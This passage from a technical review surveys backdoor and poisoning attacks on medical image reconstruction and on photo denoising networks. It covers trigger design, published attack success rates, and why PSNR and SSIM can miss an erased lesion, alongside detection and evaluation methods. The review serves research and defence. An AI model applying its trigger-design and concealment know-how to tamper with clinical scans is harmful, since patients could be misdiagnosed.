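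LPIPS tends to agree with human impressions of similarity. According to *Data and Physics driven Deep Learning Models for Fast MRI Reconstruction* (2024), it is more sensitive to perceptual quality, while PSNR and SSIM are more sensitive to pixel accuracy and false positives. A medical reconstruction with convincing but invented texture can therefore score well on LPIPS. Some researchers have built similar measures from networks trained on MRI data, which removes the mismatch between photographs and MRI scans, but these measures still do not test for disease.

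Jiang and colleagues found another weakness when they used LPIPS to measure how visible their triggers were. Of the seven triggers, a 16-by-16 patch in the corner of a 128-by-128 photograph had the lowest LPIPS on all four test datasets, which would make it the best hidden. They suggest that LPIPS may be less sensitive to local, meaningless changes. Removing a small lesion is also a local change, though a meaningful one, so LPIPS over a whole scan could easily understate it.

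### An erased lesion in numbers

Suppose a backdoored network erases an 8-by-8-pixel lesion from a 320-by-320-pixel image with a peak value of 1. The lesion is 0.2 brighter than the tissue around it, and nothing else in the image changes.

The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 in each of the lesion's 64 pixels and zero in the other 102,336. The mean squared error between the tampered and untampered outputs is 64 × 0.04 / 102,400 = 0.000025, which gives a PSNR of about 46 dB and looks like near-perfect agreement. Inside the lesion alone, the mean squared error is 0.04 and the PSNR is about 14 dB.

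If the untampered reconstruction scores 32 dB against the ground truth, its mean squared error is about 0.000631. Erasing the lesion raises the error to 0.000656 and lowers the score by only about 0.17 dB. This assumes that the squared errors add, which they do if the untampered reconstruction was, on average, neither too bright nor too dark inside the lesion.

| Images compared | Area | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
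| Tampered and untampered outputs | Whole image | 46.0 dB |
| Tampered and untampered outputs | Lesion only | 14.0 dB |
| Untampered output and ground truth | Whole image | 32.0 dB |
| Tampered output and ground truth | Whole image | 31.8 dB |

A failed attack can also look like a success. The attacker's target here is the untampered output with the lesion removed, and a network that ignores the trigger and leaves the lesion in place still scores 46 dB against that target.

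SSIM is also insensitive to changes in the lesion. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the image has 98,596 window positions, and only 196 of them touch the lesion. Even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all 196, the average over the image would drop by just 0.002.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, give a general formula for the loss:

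fall in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Here f is the fraction of the image the lesion occupies, and r is the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by the mean squared error outside it. In the example, f is 0.000625 and r is about 64, which again gives 0.17 dB.

The drop in PSNR is even smaller when the error is averaged over a whole brain. Mai and colleagues consider a stroke lesion of 100 cubic millimetres, a sphere nearly 6 millimetres across, and assume that the error inside it is 100 times the error elsewhere. Erasing the lesion lowers PSNR by about 0.03 dB. For a bleed of 5 cubic millimetres, the drop is under 0.002 dB, and papers usually report PSNR to only two decimal places. Because these figures are calculated from an assumed error ratio, they show that a serious error could escape notice but don't measure how often networks make one.

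### From a similarity score to a success rate

For a classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) is a simple count:

ASR = triggered inputs assigned to the target class / all triggered inputs

The attack success rate (ASR) should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, if 65 of 100 test scans show COVID-19 and the attacker wants a COVID-19 diagnosis, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would have an ASR of 65%. Yang and colleagues' definition does not mention this exclusion, but they probably applied it, because one weak trigger in their tests had an ASR of only 2.7%.

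This is a targeted criterion, since the attacker must get one particular answer. An untargeted criterion accepts any wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues used an untargeted criterion when they attacked classifiers through a denoising network. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's label for the denoised image differed from its label for the noise-free original. Comparing the classifier's own labels is sensible here because the classifiers correctly labelled only about 63% to 72% of the clean photographs that the backdoored networks had denoised. Counting all wrong labels would therefore give a success rate of 28% or more even without a trigger. With only two classes, as in Yang and colleagues' study, the targeted and untargeted criteria are equivalent for scans outside the target class.

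A reconstruction network outputs an image, so attack success can't be counted from labels. One option is to report the average similarity between the output and the attacker's target without a success rate, as Jiang and colleagues did for their bug picture. This works when the target is unrelated to the input, because an ordinary reconstruction looks nothing like a bug. A whole-image average is unsuitable for attacks on a single lesion, as the erased-lesion example shows.

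A better definition uses a score s computed inside a marked region, and a threshold τ:

ASR = (number of triggered scans with s(F(y + t)) < τ) / (number of triggered scans)

For an attack that erases bright lesions, s could be the lesion's contrast, which is the average brightness inside its outline minus the average in a ring of tissue around it. An attack that adds a false lesion would succeed if the contrast were above the threshold.

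The tester should fix τ using clean outputs before looking at any triggered ones. Suppose that lesions in clean outputs have an average contrast of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 1% fall below 0.13. Setting τ = 0.13 would therefore give the ASR a known baseline of about 1%, the share of clean outputs that would count as erased lesions by accident.

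Choosing τ after seeing the results makes it easy to inflate the ASR. If ten triggered outputs have contrasts of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19, a threshold of 0.10 gives an ASR of 50%, while 0.18 gives 90%. But a quarter of the clean outputs would also fall below 0.18.

An output can pass the threshold even if the lesion has not disappeared. A contrast of 0.12 is unusual for a clean reconstruction, but a radiologist may still see the lesion. A study that claims a clinical effect needs a stricter threshold, ideally the contrast at which readers stop reporting the lesion.

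Error in the rest of the image also needs a limit. When Buğday and colleagues computed their perturbations, they averaged the errors inside and outside the marked region separately, so that a small region carried as much weight as everything else. The same split suits evaluation, because an attack that erases a lesion can still fail by ruining the surrounding joint.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters more for images than for labels. An untargeted criterion might require only a large error inside the region relative to the correct image, which a smear of noise would satisfy. A targeted criterion requires a particular false appearance, such as healthy tissue where the lesion was. A radiologist who saw noise would order another scan, but healthy-looking tissue could end the investigation. Combining both kinds of success in one ASR would hide this difference.

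### Concealment without a reference image

Researchers can compare F(y + t) with F(y) because they added the trigger themselves. A hospital has only the triggered data and the image reconstructed from them, so the tampering may go unnoticed even when F(y + t) differs greatly from F(y).

One check available to the hospital is the data-consistency residual. With ŷ for the raw data it received and x̂ for the network's output, this is

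‖Ax̂ − ŷ‖ / ‖ŷ‖

A large residual means that the image disagrees with the measurements, but a small one does not rule out changes in the null space of the forward operator A. Mai and colleagues point out that faster scans have a larger null space, so the check is least reliable when the network has the most to fill in. To run the check, the hospital would also need the raw k-space data and coil sensitivities, which Mai and colleagues say commercial systems do not export.

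Another approach is to reconstruct the same data with a classical method and look for disagreement. Buğday and colleagues used total variation, which favours images made of smooth areas with sharp edges. They measured PSNR, SSIM and a normalised error between the classical and learned reconstructions, for clean and perturbed k-space data. The two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, so no single cut-off could separate them reliably. Their networks had no backdoor, but the same test would suit a backdoored network. A useful summary would be the share of tampered outputs that a detector flags at a false-alarm rate of, say, 1% on clean outputs.

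A detector that compares small regions might find tampering that whole-image scores miss. A claim that an attack is undetectable should therefore always specify the detector used.

### Measures nearer to diagnosis

Region-of-interest error is the simplest improvement on a whole-image score. The tester computes the error only within a marked lesion. Making the lesion 0.2 darker gives the same squared error as making it 0.2 brighter, although the first change could hide the lesion and the second would make it more obvious. Signed contrast distinguishes the two changes, but neither measure can detect a false lesion outside the marked area. Reporting the worst error over all small regions of the image would help with that.

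Lesion detectability asks how well an observer can tell images with a lesion from images without one. The observer can be a person or a mathematical procedure called a model observer, which gives each image a score for how strongly it suggests the lesion. A common index is

d′ = (average score with lesion − average score without lesion) / standard deviation

If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a d′ of 2 means that the observer, given one image with a lesion and one without, scores the image with the lesion higher 92% of the time. At a d′ of 0 it does so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A backdoor that successfully erases lesions would lower d′ towards 0 on triggered scans and leave it unchanged on clean ones.

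To use a model observer, the tester has to specify the lesion and describe the statistics of the surrounding tissue, which is difficult when a learned network has filled in part of that tissue. Mai and colleagues found no model observer in the 263 brain MRI studies they reviewed, but their search terms did not include the names of such methods and could have missed studies that used them.

Testing an attack on a downstream model is cheaper than having radiologists read the images. *Spatial resolution enhancement using deep learning improves chest disease diagnosis*, a study of a network that sharpens CT scans, reports how many lung nodules radiologists and an AI product found, alongside PSNR and SSIM. A backdoor study could count missed nodules in the same way. The downstream model should differ from the one used to design the attack, since success might otherwise depend on features specific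 to that model. Jiang and colleagues designed their perturbation on one classifier and tested it on three others. But even if several classifiers give a wrong result, a radiologist might not see anything false in the image.

Only a reading by radiologists can settle that, and what they are asked to judge matters as much as whether they are blinded. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), two radiologists rated images without knowing the reconstruction method, the acceleration factor or the patient. The top mark on their five-point scale meant a sharp image with no detectable artifacts. A skilful forgery would also earn that mark, so this kind of rating measures how well a backdoor attack is concealed, not whether the image is diagnostically accurate.

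The evaluation in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Guided Multi-contrast MRI Reconstruction based on Content/Style Modeling* (2024) is closer to diagnosis, because two blinded readers also counted bright areas in or around brain metastases, and a count can reveal that one of these areas is missing. The test covered only three patients, and the paper warns against strong quantitative conclusions.

In *Accelerating breast MRI acquisition with generative AI models*, two radiologists compared each reconstruction with the original clinical image and graded how far it deviated. This is a good way to find false details, but radiologists in ordinary practice have no original image to compare against.

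A backdoor study could use both designs in sequence. Radiologists would first report what they see in single images, some triggered and some not, and later compare the same images with references. The first reading would show whether the attack changes the diagnosis, and the second whether radiologists can find the change when told to look for it. No reader study of this kind appears to have been published for a backdoored reconstruction network.

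### How well the scores track radiologists

PSNR and SSIM can miss an erased lesion, but they can also agree with expert ratings of image quality. Marchetto and colleagues tested ten measures on brain MRI scans of healthy volunteers who moved their heads on purpose. Two neuroradiologists and two radiographers scored one dataset, which had 22 participants and four scan types, from 1 to 5. One of the neuroradiologists scored a second dataset, which had 9 participants and one scan type. All five measures that use a reference image, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, correlated strongly with these scores.

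Correlations were strongest when the researchers restricted the measures to the brain and scaled brightness by percentiles, which kept a few extreme pixels from setting the range. They were weaker without a brain mask and with simpler scaling or none. Scoring by the worst slice instead of the average made no significant difference, perhaps because head movement usually damages many slices. The study is good evidence that these measures track widespread blurring and ghosting, but the volunteers were healthy, so it did not test whether a missing lesion would affect the scores.

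*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* deals with learned reconstruction directly.

In that 2020 paper, the competition's organisers asked radiologists to rank the top entries by how well they showed disease, and the rankings broadly agreed with SSIM. The agreement was weaker between close competitors. Two teams had nearly identical SSIM scores, and the radiologists slightly preferred the lower-scoring one.

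The radiologists also disagreed with each other. Mai and colleagues report the six readers' agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.457 at fourfold acceleration and 0.386 at eightfold, but 0.781 in a separate track that tested how well networks transferred to unfamiliar data. It generally improved as the SSIM scores moved further apart. In the same challenge, leading networks erased some abnormalities without a matching fall in SSIM. SSIM can therefore rank whole methods sensibly but miss the kind of error a backdoor would cause.

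In *Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists' diagnostic confidence*, Pryde, Rioux and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists about particular diagnoses instead of general image quality. They scanned 16 patients with diagnosed or suspected stroke and two healthy volunteers, then removed k-space data to simulate accelerations of up to seven times. Three neuroradiologists looked for acute stroke, graded older damage from poor blood supply, and rated their confidence in each judgement. To make patients harder to remember, the researchers spread the images over six weeks and showed at most two versions of the same scan a week. Each task produced 378 confidence scores.

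For the older damage, SSIM had a correlation of 0.50 with the radiologists' confidence, and the best of the five measures reached 0.55. For acute stroke, SSIM's correlation was 0.05. The radiologists identified every acute stroke correctly at every acceleration, and their confidence hardly varied. They also had a second type of scan, which the researchers had not accelerated and which shows acute stroke clearly. These results show that SSIM can fall without diagnosis getting worse, but not that SSIM fails to reflect a loss of diagnostic information.

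For CT, *Benchmarking deep learning‐based low‐dose CT image denoising algorithms* describes PSNR and SSIM as usually inconsistent with human readers' judgments. It cites studies in which visual information fidelity, which measures how much information an image conveys to human vision, correlated better with those judgments in both CT and MRI.

Few studies directly compare pixel-based scores with human readers' assessments. Of the 263 studies in Mai and colleagues' review, 84 recorded a pixel-based score and 57 used human readers, but only 18 did both on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between a pixel-based score and radiologists' diagnostic ratings for learned brain reconstruction. These counts are minimums because the reviewers classified the studies from titles, abstracts and index terms.

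One study in the review shows that a scan can rate well overall but still show a small abnormality less clearly. Two blinded neuroradiologists compared 66 pairs of brain MRI examinations, each with a two-minute protocol that used machine learning in reconstruction and a ten-minute protocol. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 pairs and found no significant difference in overall diagnostic quality. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that suggested a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan, partly because that scan used thicker slices.

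## Experiments on medical reconstruction and raw scanner data

Very few researchers have tested backdoors on medical image reconstruction or raw scanner data. Taneja and colleagues attacked reconstruction networks in 2022. In 2024 Yang and colleagues put a trigger in raw CT data, although their backdoor was in a diagnostic classifier. Both findings are early, and neither appears to have been replicated in print. Other groups have poisoned medical networks that produce images without reconstructing them, and their results show how much damage one dishonest hospital can do to a shared model.

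### Two-level attacks on reconstruction networks

Taneja and colleagues used bi-level optimisation because heuristic attacks performed poorly on reconstruction networks. In a heuristic attack, the attacker chooses the trigger by rule of thumb, and a small white square is a typical choice.

The attacker chooses the trigger, but the victim's training determines how the network responds to it. A bi-level attack takes that training into account:

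choose δ to minimise L_attack(θ*(δ))

where θ*(δ) is the set of weights θ that minimises L_train(θ, δ)

Here δ is whatever the attacker controls, such as the trigger pattern. The inner level is the victim's training, which finds the weights that give the lowest ordinary error on a dataset containing the poisoned examples. The outer level adjusts δ so that the resulting network turns triggered inputs into the target output. This is the general form of such an attack, but Taneja and colleagues do not define their two levels in their abstract.

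A toy model shows why the inner level matters. Suppose a network can fade out a lesion in proportion to one feature of its input, and training sets the strength of this response, w. In clean scans the feature varies around zero with variance v, and any fading is an error. A fraction p of the training scans carry a trigger that adds 1 to the feature, and their reference images show the lesion completely removed. Training then minimises

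w²v + p(w − 1)²

and arrives at w = p/(v + p). With 5% of the scans poisoned, a trigger that resembles ordinary variation between patients (v = 1) removes about 5% of the lesion. A trigger that changes something nearly constant in clean scans (v = 0.01) removes about 83%. Finding w is the inner problem, and finding the trigger that makes w large is the outer one. An attacker who picks a trigger by rule of thumb solves neither and may end up with the 5% version.

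A real network has millions of weights, so the attacker cannot solve the inner problem with a formula and has to approximate the solution. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-Level Trigger Optimization*, Sun and colleagues did this to attack contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise similar pictures without labels. Their inner level simulates the training of a substitute for the victim's network, and their outer level keeps triggered pictures close to the target class throughout that training. They report a 99% attack success rate on a set of photographs with 1% of the training data poisoned. This result does not show how well the attack would work on reconstruction, where the network has to output a whole image.

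The abstract of Taneja and colleagues' five-page conference paper reports a "significant improvement" over the heuristic attacks. It mentions misdiagnosis as a risk, but gives no scores and does not specify the dataset, architecture, poisoning rate or type of scanner. The improved attack could still be weak. For example, if its success rate rose from 5% to 25%, it would still fail on three scans in four. The result is best read as a warning to testers that a reconstruction network that resists a white square may still be vulnerable to a trigger designed around its training.

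Four years later, nobody appears to have extended the bi-level attack to a named MRI or CT dataset. The closest later experiments, including those of Jiang and colleagues, use ordinary photographs.

### A learned trigger in CT raw data

Yang and colleagues tested whether a trigger can pass through CT reconstruction, activate a backdoor in a COVID-19 classifier and stay hidden in the image. They reconstructed the images with filtered back-projection (FBP), which has no trained weights, so their experiment had no reconstruction network to backdoor.

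The trigger is hard to hide because filtered back projection (FBP) amplifies sharp edges in the sinogram and spreads each reading along a line. A small bright square in the sinogram therefore becomes a band of streaks across the image.

They first train the classifier on clean scans as a warm-up. They need a reasonably good classifier because the next step uses its gradients, which measure how much the classifier's error would change if a value in the data changed slightly. An untrained classifier's gradients contain little useful information.

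Yang and colleagues then make two maps for each training scan. The reconstruction map comes from the squared error between the FBP image and a ground-truth image. They set it to zero wherever the gradient is below the scan's median and rescale the rest. The diagnosis map comes from the classifier's error and marks where a change would most affect the diagnosis. They multiply the two maps position by position to get a trigger for each scan, then add up the triggers over the training set to get a single pattern for all patients.

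Finally, they add the pattern to raw data and train the classifier on the resulting poisoned examples. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker only has to add the same pattern to a new patient's sinogram.

The published formulas do not fully match this description. The formula for the final trigger adds up only the reconstruction maps, which would leave out the diagnosis and is probably a misprint. The formulas also take both gradients with respect to the reconstructed image, although the trigger belongs in the sinogram, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how they get from the image to the sinogram.

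It is also unclear why the reconstruction map should make a trigger hard to see. For squared error, the gradient at an image pixel is proportional to R(y) − x̂, the FBP value minus the ground-truth value, so the map keeps the half of the pixels where FBP is brightest relative to the ground truth. Yang and colleagues link to their code, which may settle these questions, but the formulas alone are not enough to repeat the experiment.

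### FIBA's frequency trigger

Yang and colleagues compared their trigger with a white patch, as in *BadNets*, and with the frequency trigger from *FIBA*. Each spatial frequency in an image has an amplitude (the strength of its pattern) and a phase (the pattern's position). The FIBA attack mixes the amplitudes of the broadest patterns in a scan with those of an unrelated photograph and leaves the phases unchanged. Because phase largely determines where edges and organs appear, the altered scan keeps its anatomy and differs mainly in shading.

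The FIBA team compared this trigger with others on three medical tasks:

| Task | Share of training data poisoned | White patch | Image warping | FIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions | 10% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Outlining kidney tumours in CT | 30% | 59.0% | 21.7% | 71.4% |
| Detecting artifacts in endoscopy images | 20% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 16.6% |

The percentages in the last three columns are attack success rates. They can't be compared directly from row to row because they are measured differently for each task: by whole images for classification, by tumour pixels labelled as kidney for outlining, and by boxes around artifacts labelled as instruments for detection. Still, triggers that almost always worked on a classifier were much less reliable on the other tasks, even though the team poisoned more of the data. This fits Taneja and colleagues' finding that success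 against classifiers does not carry over to reconstruction.

The lower success rates may also include ordinary mistakes. A clean network sometimes labels tumour as kidney, and FIBA does not report how often. With the warping trigger, the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas was 49.8%, compared with 53.1% for the same network on clean scans. Most of that trigger's 21.7% success rate could therefore be unrelated to the backdoor.

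A frequency trigger can easily respond to the wrong input. In the skin-lesion experiment, the amplitudes of other photographs activated the backdoor 83% of the time. After the team trained the network to ignore those photographs, the rate fell to 7%. Tests of a frequency trigger on scanner data would need a similar check, because scans differ naturally in brightness and shading.

The idea has an obvious counterpart in MRI, where the raw data are spatial frequencies, but no one appears to have published a test of a FIBA trigger on an MRI reconstruction network. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* describes backdoors in medical imaging as an established research area, and the frequency-trigger work it cites deals with analyzing finished images.

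### How the CT triggers compare

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the FIBA trigger, one with amplitudes from a reconstructed image and one with amplitudes from raw data. They also tested their own trigger with the diagnosis map but not the reconstruction map.

| Trigger in the CT raw data | Accuracy on clean scans | ASR | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean classifier) | 99.83% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
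| *BadNets* patch | 99.54% | 98.13% | 16.17 dB | 0.618 |
| FIBA, from a reconstructed image | 99.30% | 99.61% | 37.86 dB | 0.958 |
| FIBA, from raw data | 99.67% | 92.08% | 34.05 dB | 0.977 |
| Learned, diagnosis map only | 99.76% | 100.00% | 5.31 dB | 0.047 |
| Learned, both maps | 99.18% | 98.38% | 42.00 dB | 0.979 |

The learned trigger's advantage is in image quality. One version of FIBA had a higher success rate, and even the crude patch came within 0.3 percentage points. But the patch badly damaged the image, as expected, because FBP spreads it into streaks. The learned trigger had the highest PSNR by more than 4 dB, but its SSIM was only 0.002 higher than that of the raw-data version of FIBA.

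The error rate on clean scans rose from 0.17% to 0.82%, which is almost five times as many wrong diagnoses. Yang and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as light, and it is small in absolute terms, so a hospital would need a large test set to notice it.

Yang and colleagues include a row for the diagnosis map alone to show that the reconstruction map protects the image. PSNR rose from 5 dB to 42 dB when they added the reconstruction map. However, this map also rescales the trigger, and a weaker trigger is harder to see wherever it is placed. FBP is linear, so halving the trigger halves the change it makes in the image. Yang and colleagues do not report a test that separates the two explanations, which would require weakening the diagnosis-only trigger until it was as hard to see as the trigger made with both maps, then measuring its success rate again.

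### What the trigger-strength results show

Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of their trigger. In the table below, the weakest trigger has a strength of 1, and the main comparison used a strength of 10. The last column comes from a simple model of the error in the image, which is explained below the table.

| Relative strength | ASR | Reported PSNR | PSNR from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
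| 1 | 2.70% | 43.74 dB | 43.74 dB |
| 3 | 97.86% | 43.56 dB | 43.57 dB |
| 5 | 98.64% | 43.24 dB | 43.25 dB |
| 7 | 98.64% | 42.80 dB | 42.81 dB |
| 10 | 98.38% | 42.00 dB | 42.00 dB |

Tripling the strength of the weakest trigger raised the attack success rate from 2.70% to 97.86%. Further increases barely changed it. A strength of 5 gave a slightly higher success rate and a better image than the recommended strength of 10. Accuracy on clean scans was the only measure that was better at 10 (99.18%, against 98.62% at 5). Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error ranges, so these small differences may be due to chance.

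The PSNR values suggest that the researchers did not compare each triggered image with its own untriggered version, although the blank scores for the clean baseline suggested that they did. If they had, making the trigger ten times stronger would lower PSNR by 20 dB with a linear method such as FBP, but the reported fall is only 1.74 dB.

The model in the last column assumes that the mean squared error has a fixed part plus a part that grows with the square of the trigger's strength:

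MSE = a + b·(strength)²

The values at strengths 1 and 10 determine a and b, and the model then predicts the other three values to within about 0.01 dB. This close fit suggests that the reference was a separate ground-truth image and that a is the ordinary error of FBP. If so, a clean reconstruction would score about 43.8 dB, and the full-strength trigger would lower that by about 1.8 dB. Measured against the untriggered image instead, the triggered image would score about 47 dB.

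That supports the claim that the trigger does little visible harm, at least by PSNR. Yang and colleagues did not run a reader study, so this result does not show that a radiologist would miss the trigger. They also did not test whether software could detect it in the sinogram, where every attacked scan contains the same added pattern.

### Access, data and missing controls

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that hackers only need access to the scanner holds only after someone has poisoned the classifier's training. To design the trigger, the attacker also needs labelled training scans and a working classifier from which to compute gradients.

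An attacker might be able to compute the trigger on a substitute classifier, but this experiment does not test that because all the classifiers use the VGG architecture. The poisoning rate is also missing, so it is hard to judge how much influence over the training data the attacker needs. If the attack required poisoning half of the scans, a dishonest supplier could still carry it out, but a contributor to a shared dataset would have little chance of succeeding.

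Yang and colleagues also do not report how a clean classifier responds to triggered scans. They built the trigger from a classifier's gradients, so part of its effect might come from the pattern itself rather than the backdoor, as with Jiang and colleagues' trigger. The 2.70% at the lowest strength does not rule this out, since a clean classifier might also start to fail as the pattern gets stronger.

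The scans came from a public collection of 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the images, rather than 80% of the patients, to training. Adjacent slices of one person's chest look very similar, and a test slice with two neighbours has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of them in the training set. The near-perfect accuracy may therefore partly reflect recognition of patients seen in training. The researchers also do not explain how they obtained raw data from what they describe as a dataset of scans, so the sinograms may have been simulated from finished images.

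Reviewers gave the paper by Yang and colleagues scores of 1, 3 and 6 on a six-point scale, according to the reviews published by the conference, and none changed their score after reading the response. The most favourable reviewer praised the new threat scenario and the balance between image quality and attack success. The harshest reviewer thought the results did not support the main claims. Two of the three senior reviewers recommended acceptance, and the third questioned the work's practical use.

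One reviewer asked for tests on another architecture, such as ResNet-18, and a comparison with other invisible triggers. Yang and colleagues promised both, but the published paper has results only for VGG and compares their trigger only with *BadNets* and FIBA. Another reviewer suggested discussing different CT scanning settings, which the published paper does not do. These settings could matter a great deal, since a trigger designed for one arrangement of rays may not suit another. Yang and colleagues also planned to extend the attack to segmentation and prediction, but they do not appear to have done so.

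### Poisoned image synthesis

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2022) poisoned a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces medical images from scratch. In a GAN, a generator network creates images, and a competing discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Hospitals could use the generated images to enlarge small datasets without sharing patients' scans.

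Jin and Li simulated four hospitals that trained a shared generator on skin photographs or chest X-rays, while each kept its own discriminator. One malicious hospital pasted the same patch, covering between 0.4% and 6.25% of the image, onto all of its training images. Its discriminator could then recognise real images by the patch alone, so its generator received no useful guidance. When the server averaged the four generators, the damage spread to the other hospitals.

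The generated images became visibly distorted. With a medium-sized patch, their LPIPS distance from real images rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign skin lesions and from 0.37 to 0.62 for healthy chests. A larger patch did not always do more harm, which makes sense because the patch affects the shared generator only through the malicious hospital's discriminator.

Although it is called a backdoor, this attack does not meet the definition that applies to reconstruction, because nobody adds a trigger after training and all of the generator's output gets worse. The task also differs from reconstruction because the generator starts from random noise and a label. It has no raw data from a patient, so there is no single correct image against which to measure error.

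Jin and Li's defence identifies the malicious hospital by its generator's unusually high training loss. The server gives less weight to hospitals whose reported losses are repeatedly outliers. This reduced the average LPIPS distance for chest X-rays to 0.41, compared with 0.64 for retraining on clean images, 0.65 for data augmentation (flipping or rotating the training images) and 0.79 for a more robust way of combining the hospitals' updates. The defence depends on hospitals reporting their losses honestly. It may also fail against a reconstruction backdoor, because a network that learns both the normal task and the false one well would have a low loss.

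Their journal article extended their workshop paper, which did not cover images with diagnostic labels. They named diffusion models and frequency triggers like FIBA's as subjects for future work.

### Poisoned MRI-to-CT translation

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to reconstruction. Their network turns a brain MRI scan into a synthetic CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without giving the patient a real CT scan. Like many reconstruction networks, it learns from pairs of images and must produce an accurate value at every point.

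Four hospitals trained the network together, and a fifth provided patients for an independent test. The researchers poisoned one hospital's data at a time by mixing random noise into both the MRI and CT scans. They then measured the average error in Hounsfield units (HU), the standard scale of CT brightness, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The results for the fifth hospital show how far the damage travelled:

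| Poisoned hospital | Patients | 100% noise, averaging | 100% noise, median | 10% noise, averaging | 10% noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 192 HU | 115 HU | 111 HU | 111 HU |
| B | 14 | 223 HU | 111 HU | 104 HU | 108 HU |
| C | 21 | 624 HU | 124 HU | 119 HU | 109 HU |
| D | 29 | 787 HU | 131 HU | 121 HU | 109 HU |

Without poisoning, the error was 107 HU when the server averaged the hospitals' updates and 109 HU when it took the median. Replacing all of hospital D's data with noise raised the error under averaging to 787 HU, which made the synthetic scans useless. Hospitals C and D did the most damage, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to these hospitals having more patients. Taking the median removed most of the damage, but the error was still about 20% above normal when hospital D was poisoned.

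Light poisoning had a smaller effect but was harder to counter. With 10% noise, averaging sometimes did as well as the median. Raggio and colleagues suggest that noise this slight may be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between hospitals' scanners. They warn that small, systematic errors in brightness could pass routine quality checks and distort the calculation of a patient's radiation dose.

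The experiment has no trigger and no target output, so it measures sabotage rather than a backdoor. The network also starts from a finished MRI image and has no step that checks its output against raw data. A reconstruction network with data consistency might correct some of the damage. The median's success against pure noise is only weak evidence that it would stop a backdoor, because an attacker who trained on mostly genuine scans could send far less unusual updates.

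Raggio and colleagues believed their study was the first security evaluation of federated image translation. They used four training hospitals and cautioned that larger networks of hospitals might behave differently.

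## Experiments and theory from outside medical imaging

Researchers have tested backdoors more thoroughly on photographs than on medical scans. The closest substitutes for reconstruction are denoising and super-resolution, which also recover an image x from imperfect data y = Ax + e. In denoising, A leaves the image unchanged and only the noise e degrades it. In super-resolution, A shrinks the image. Guo and colleagues shrank photographs to a quarter of their width and height, which left one known pixel for every sixteen unknown ones. A single-coil MRI scan at fourfold acceleration has one measurement for every four unknown pixels.

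The photo results apply best to reconstruction networks that clean up a zero-filled or filtered back-projection image, because that task is nearly the same as photo denoising. They apply less well to networks that work with raw data. A patch in the corner of a photograph changes only the pixels it covers, but a change to one k-space value adds faint stripes across the whole MRI image. K-space values are also complex numbers whose magnitudes vary enormously, so the limit photo researchers use to keep a trigger faint, a few brightness levels out of 255, has no direct equivalent there.

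The photo experiments also don't test data consistency. A network whose last step restores every measured k-space value could still change the null component, but it could not turn a knee scan into a picture of a bug. But an attacker who trained the network might weaken this step.

### The image-to-image attack

Jiang and colleagues attacked five networks (DPIR, SCUNet, MPRNet, MIRNet and ESRGAN) on denoising and super-resolution. They tried seven triggers and four ways of balancing the clean and backdoor losses, for a total of 280 backdoored networks. The target output was always the bug picture.

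Six of the triggers came from work on classifiers: a fixed pattern of noise, a colour shift, a photo filter, a patch, a faint overlay of the bug and a faint reflection of it. The seventh was an optimised perturbation, a single faint pattern computed before backdoor training to push a working network's output towards the bug for many different photographs.

One of the balancing methods, PCGrad, deals with conflicts between the two tasks. Let g_clean and g_backdoor be the gradients of the two losses, which training follows to adjust the weights. If they point in partly opposite directions, the method replaces the second with

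g_backdoor − (g_backdoor · g_clean / ‖g_clean‖²) g_clean

This removes the part of the backdoor update that would directly undo the clean update. The table gives ESRGAN's results with this method. Every score is an SSIM value, measured against the correct photograph for clean performance and against the bug for attack effect.

| Trigger | Denoising, clean performance | Denoising, attack effect | Super-resolution, clean performance | Super-resolution, attack effect |
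|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.9112 | – | 0.8650 | – |
| Fixed noise | 0.5912 | 0.9968 | 0.8752 | 0.9907 |
| Colour shift | 0.7892 | 0.9990 | 0.7274 | 0.7271 |
| Photo filter | 0.7715 | 0.9872 | 0.8112 | 0.7494 |
| Patch | 0.4988 | 0.9729 | 0.8546 | 0.2688 |
| Overlay of the bug | 0.8679 | 0.9767 | 0.8460 | 0.5862 |
| Reflection of the bug | 0.8807 | 0.9891 | 0.8113 | 0.4314 |
| Optimised perturbation | 0.9086 | 0.9992 | 0.8728 | 0.9969 |

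The patch failed on both tasks. The denoiser learned to output the bug image but became bad at denoising, while the super-resolution network kept working but barely learned to output the bug image. Its attack effect of 0.2688 is close to nothing, since Guo and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.10 between original photographs and the unrelated target image that this attack uses.

A fixed noise trigger ruined the denoiser but worked well in super-resolution. This is probably because a convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods, where the trigger looks like the ordinary noise that a denoiser has to remove. Low-dose CT networks also have to remove noise, so a noise-like trigger may work poorly in them too.

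The optimised perturbation was the most reliable trigger, with the highest combined score in 34 of the 40 combinations of network, task and balancing method. Its weakest results were on SCUNet in super-resolution, where the attack effect was between 0.86 and 0.91.
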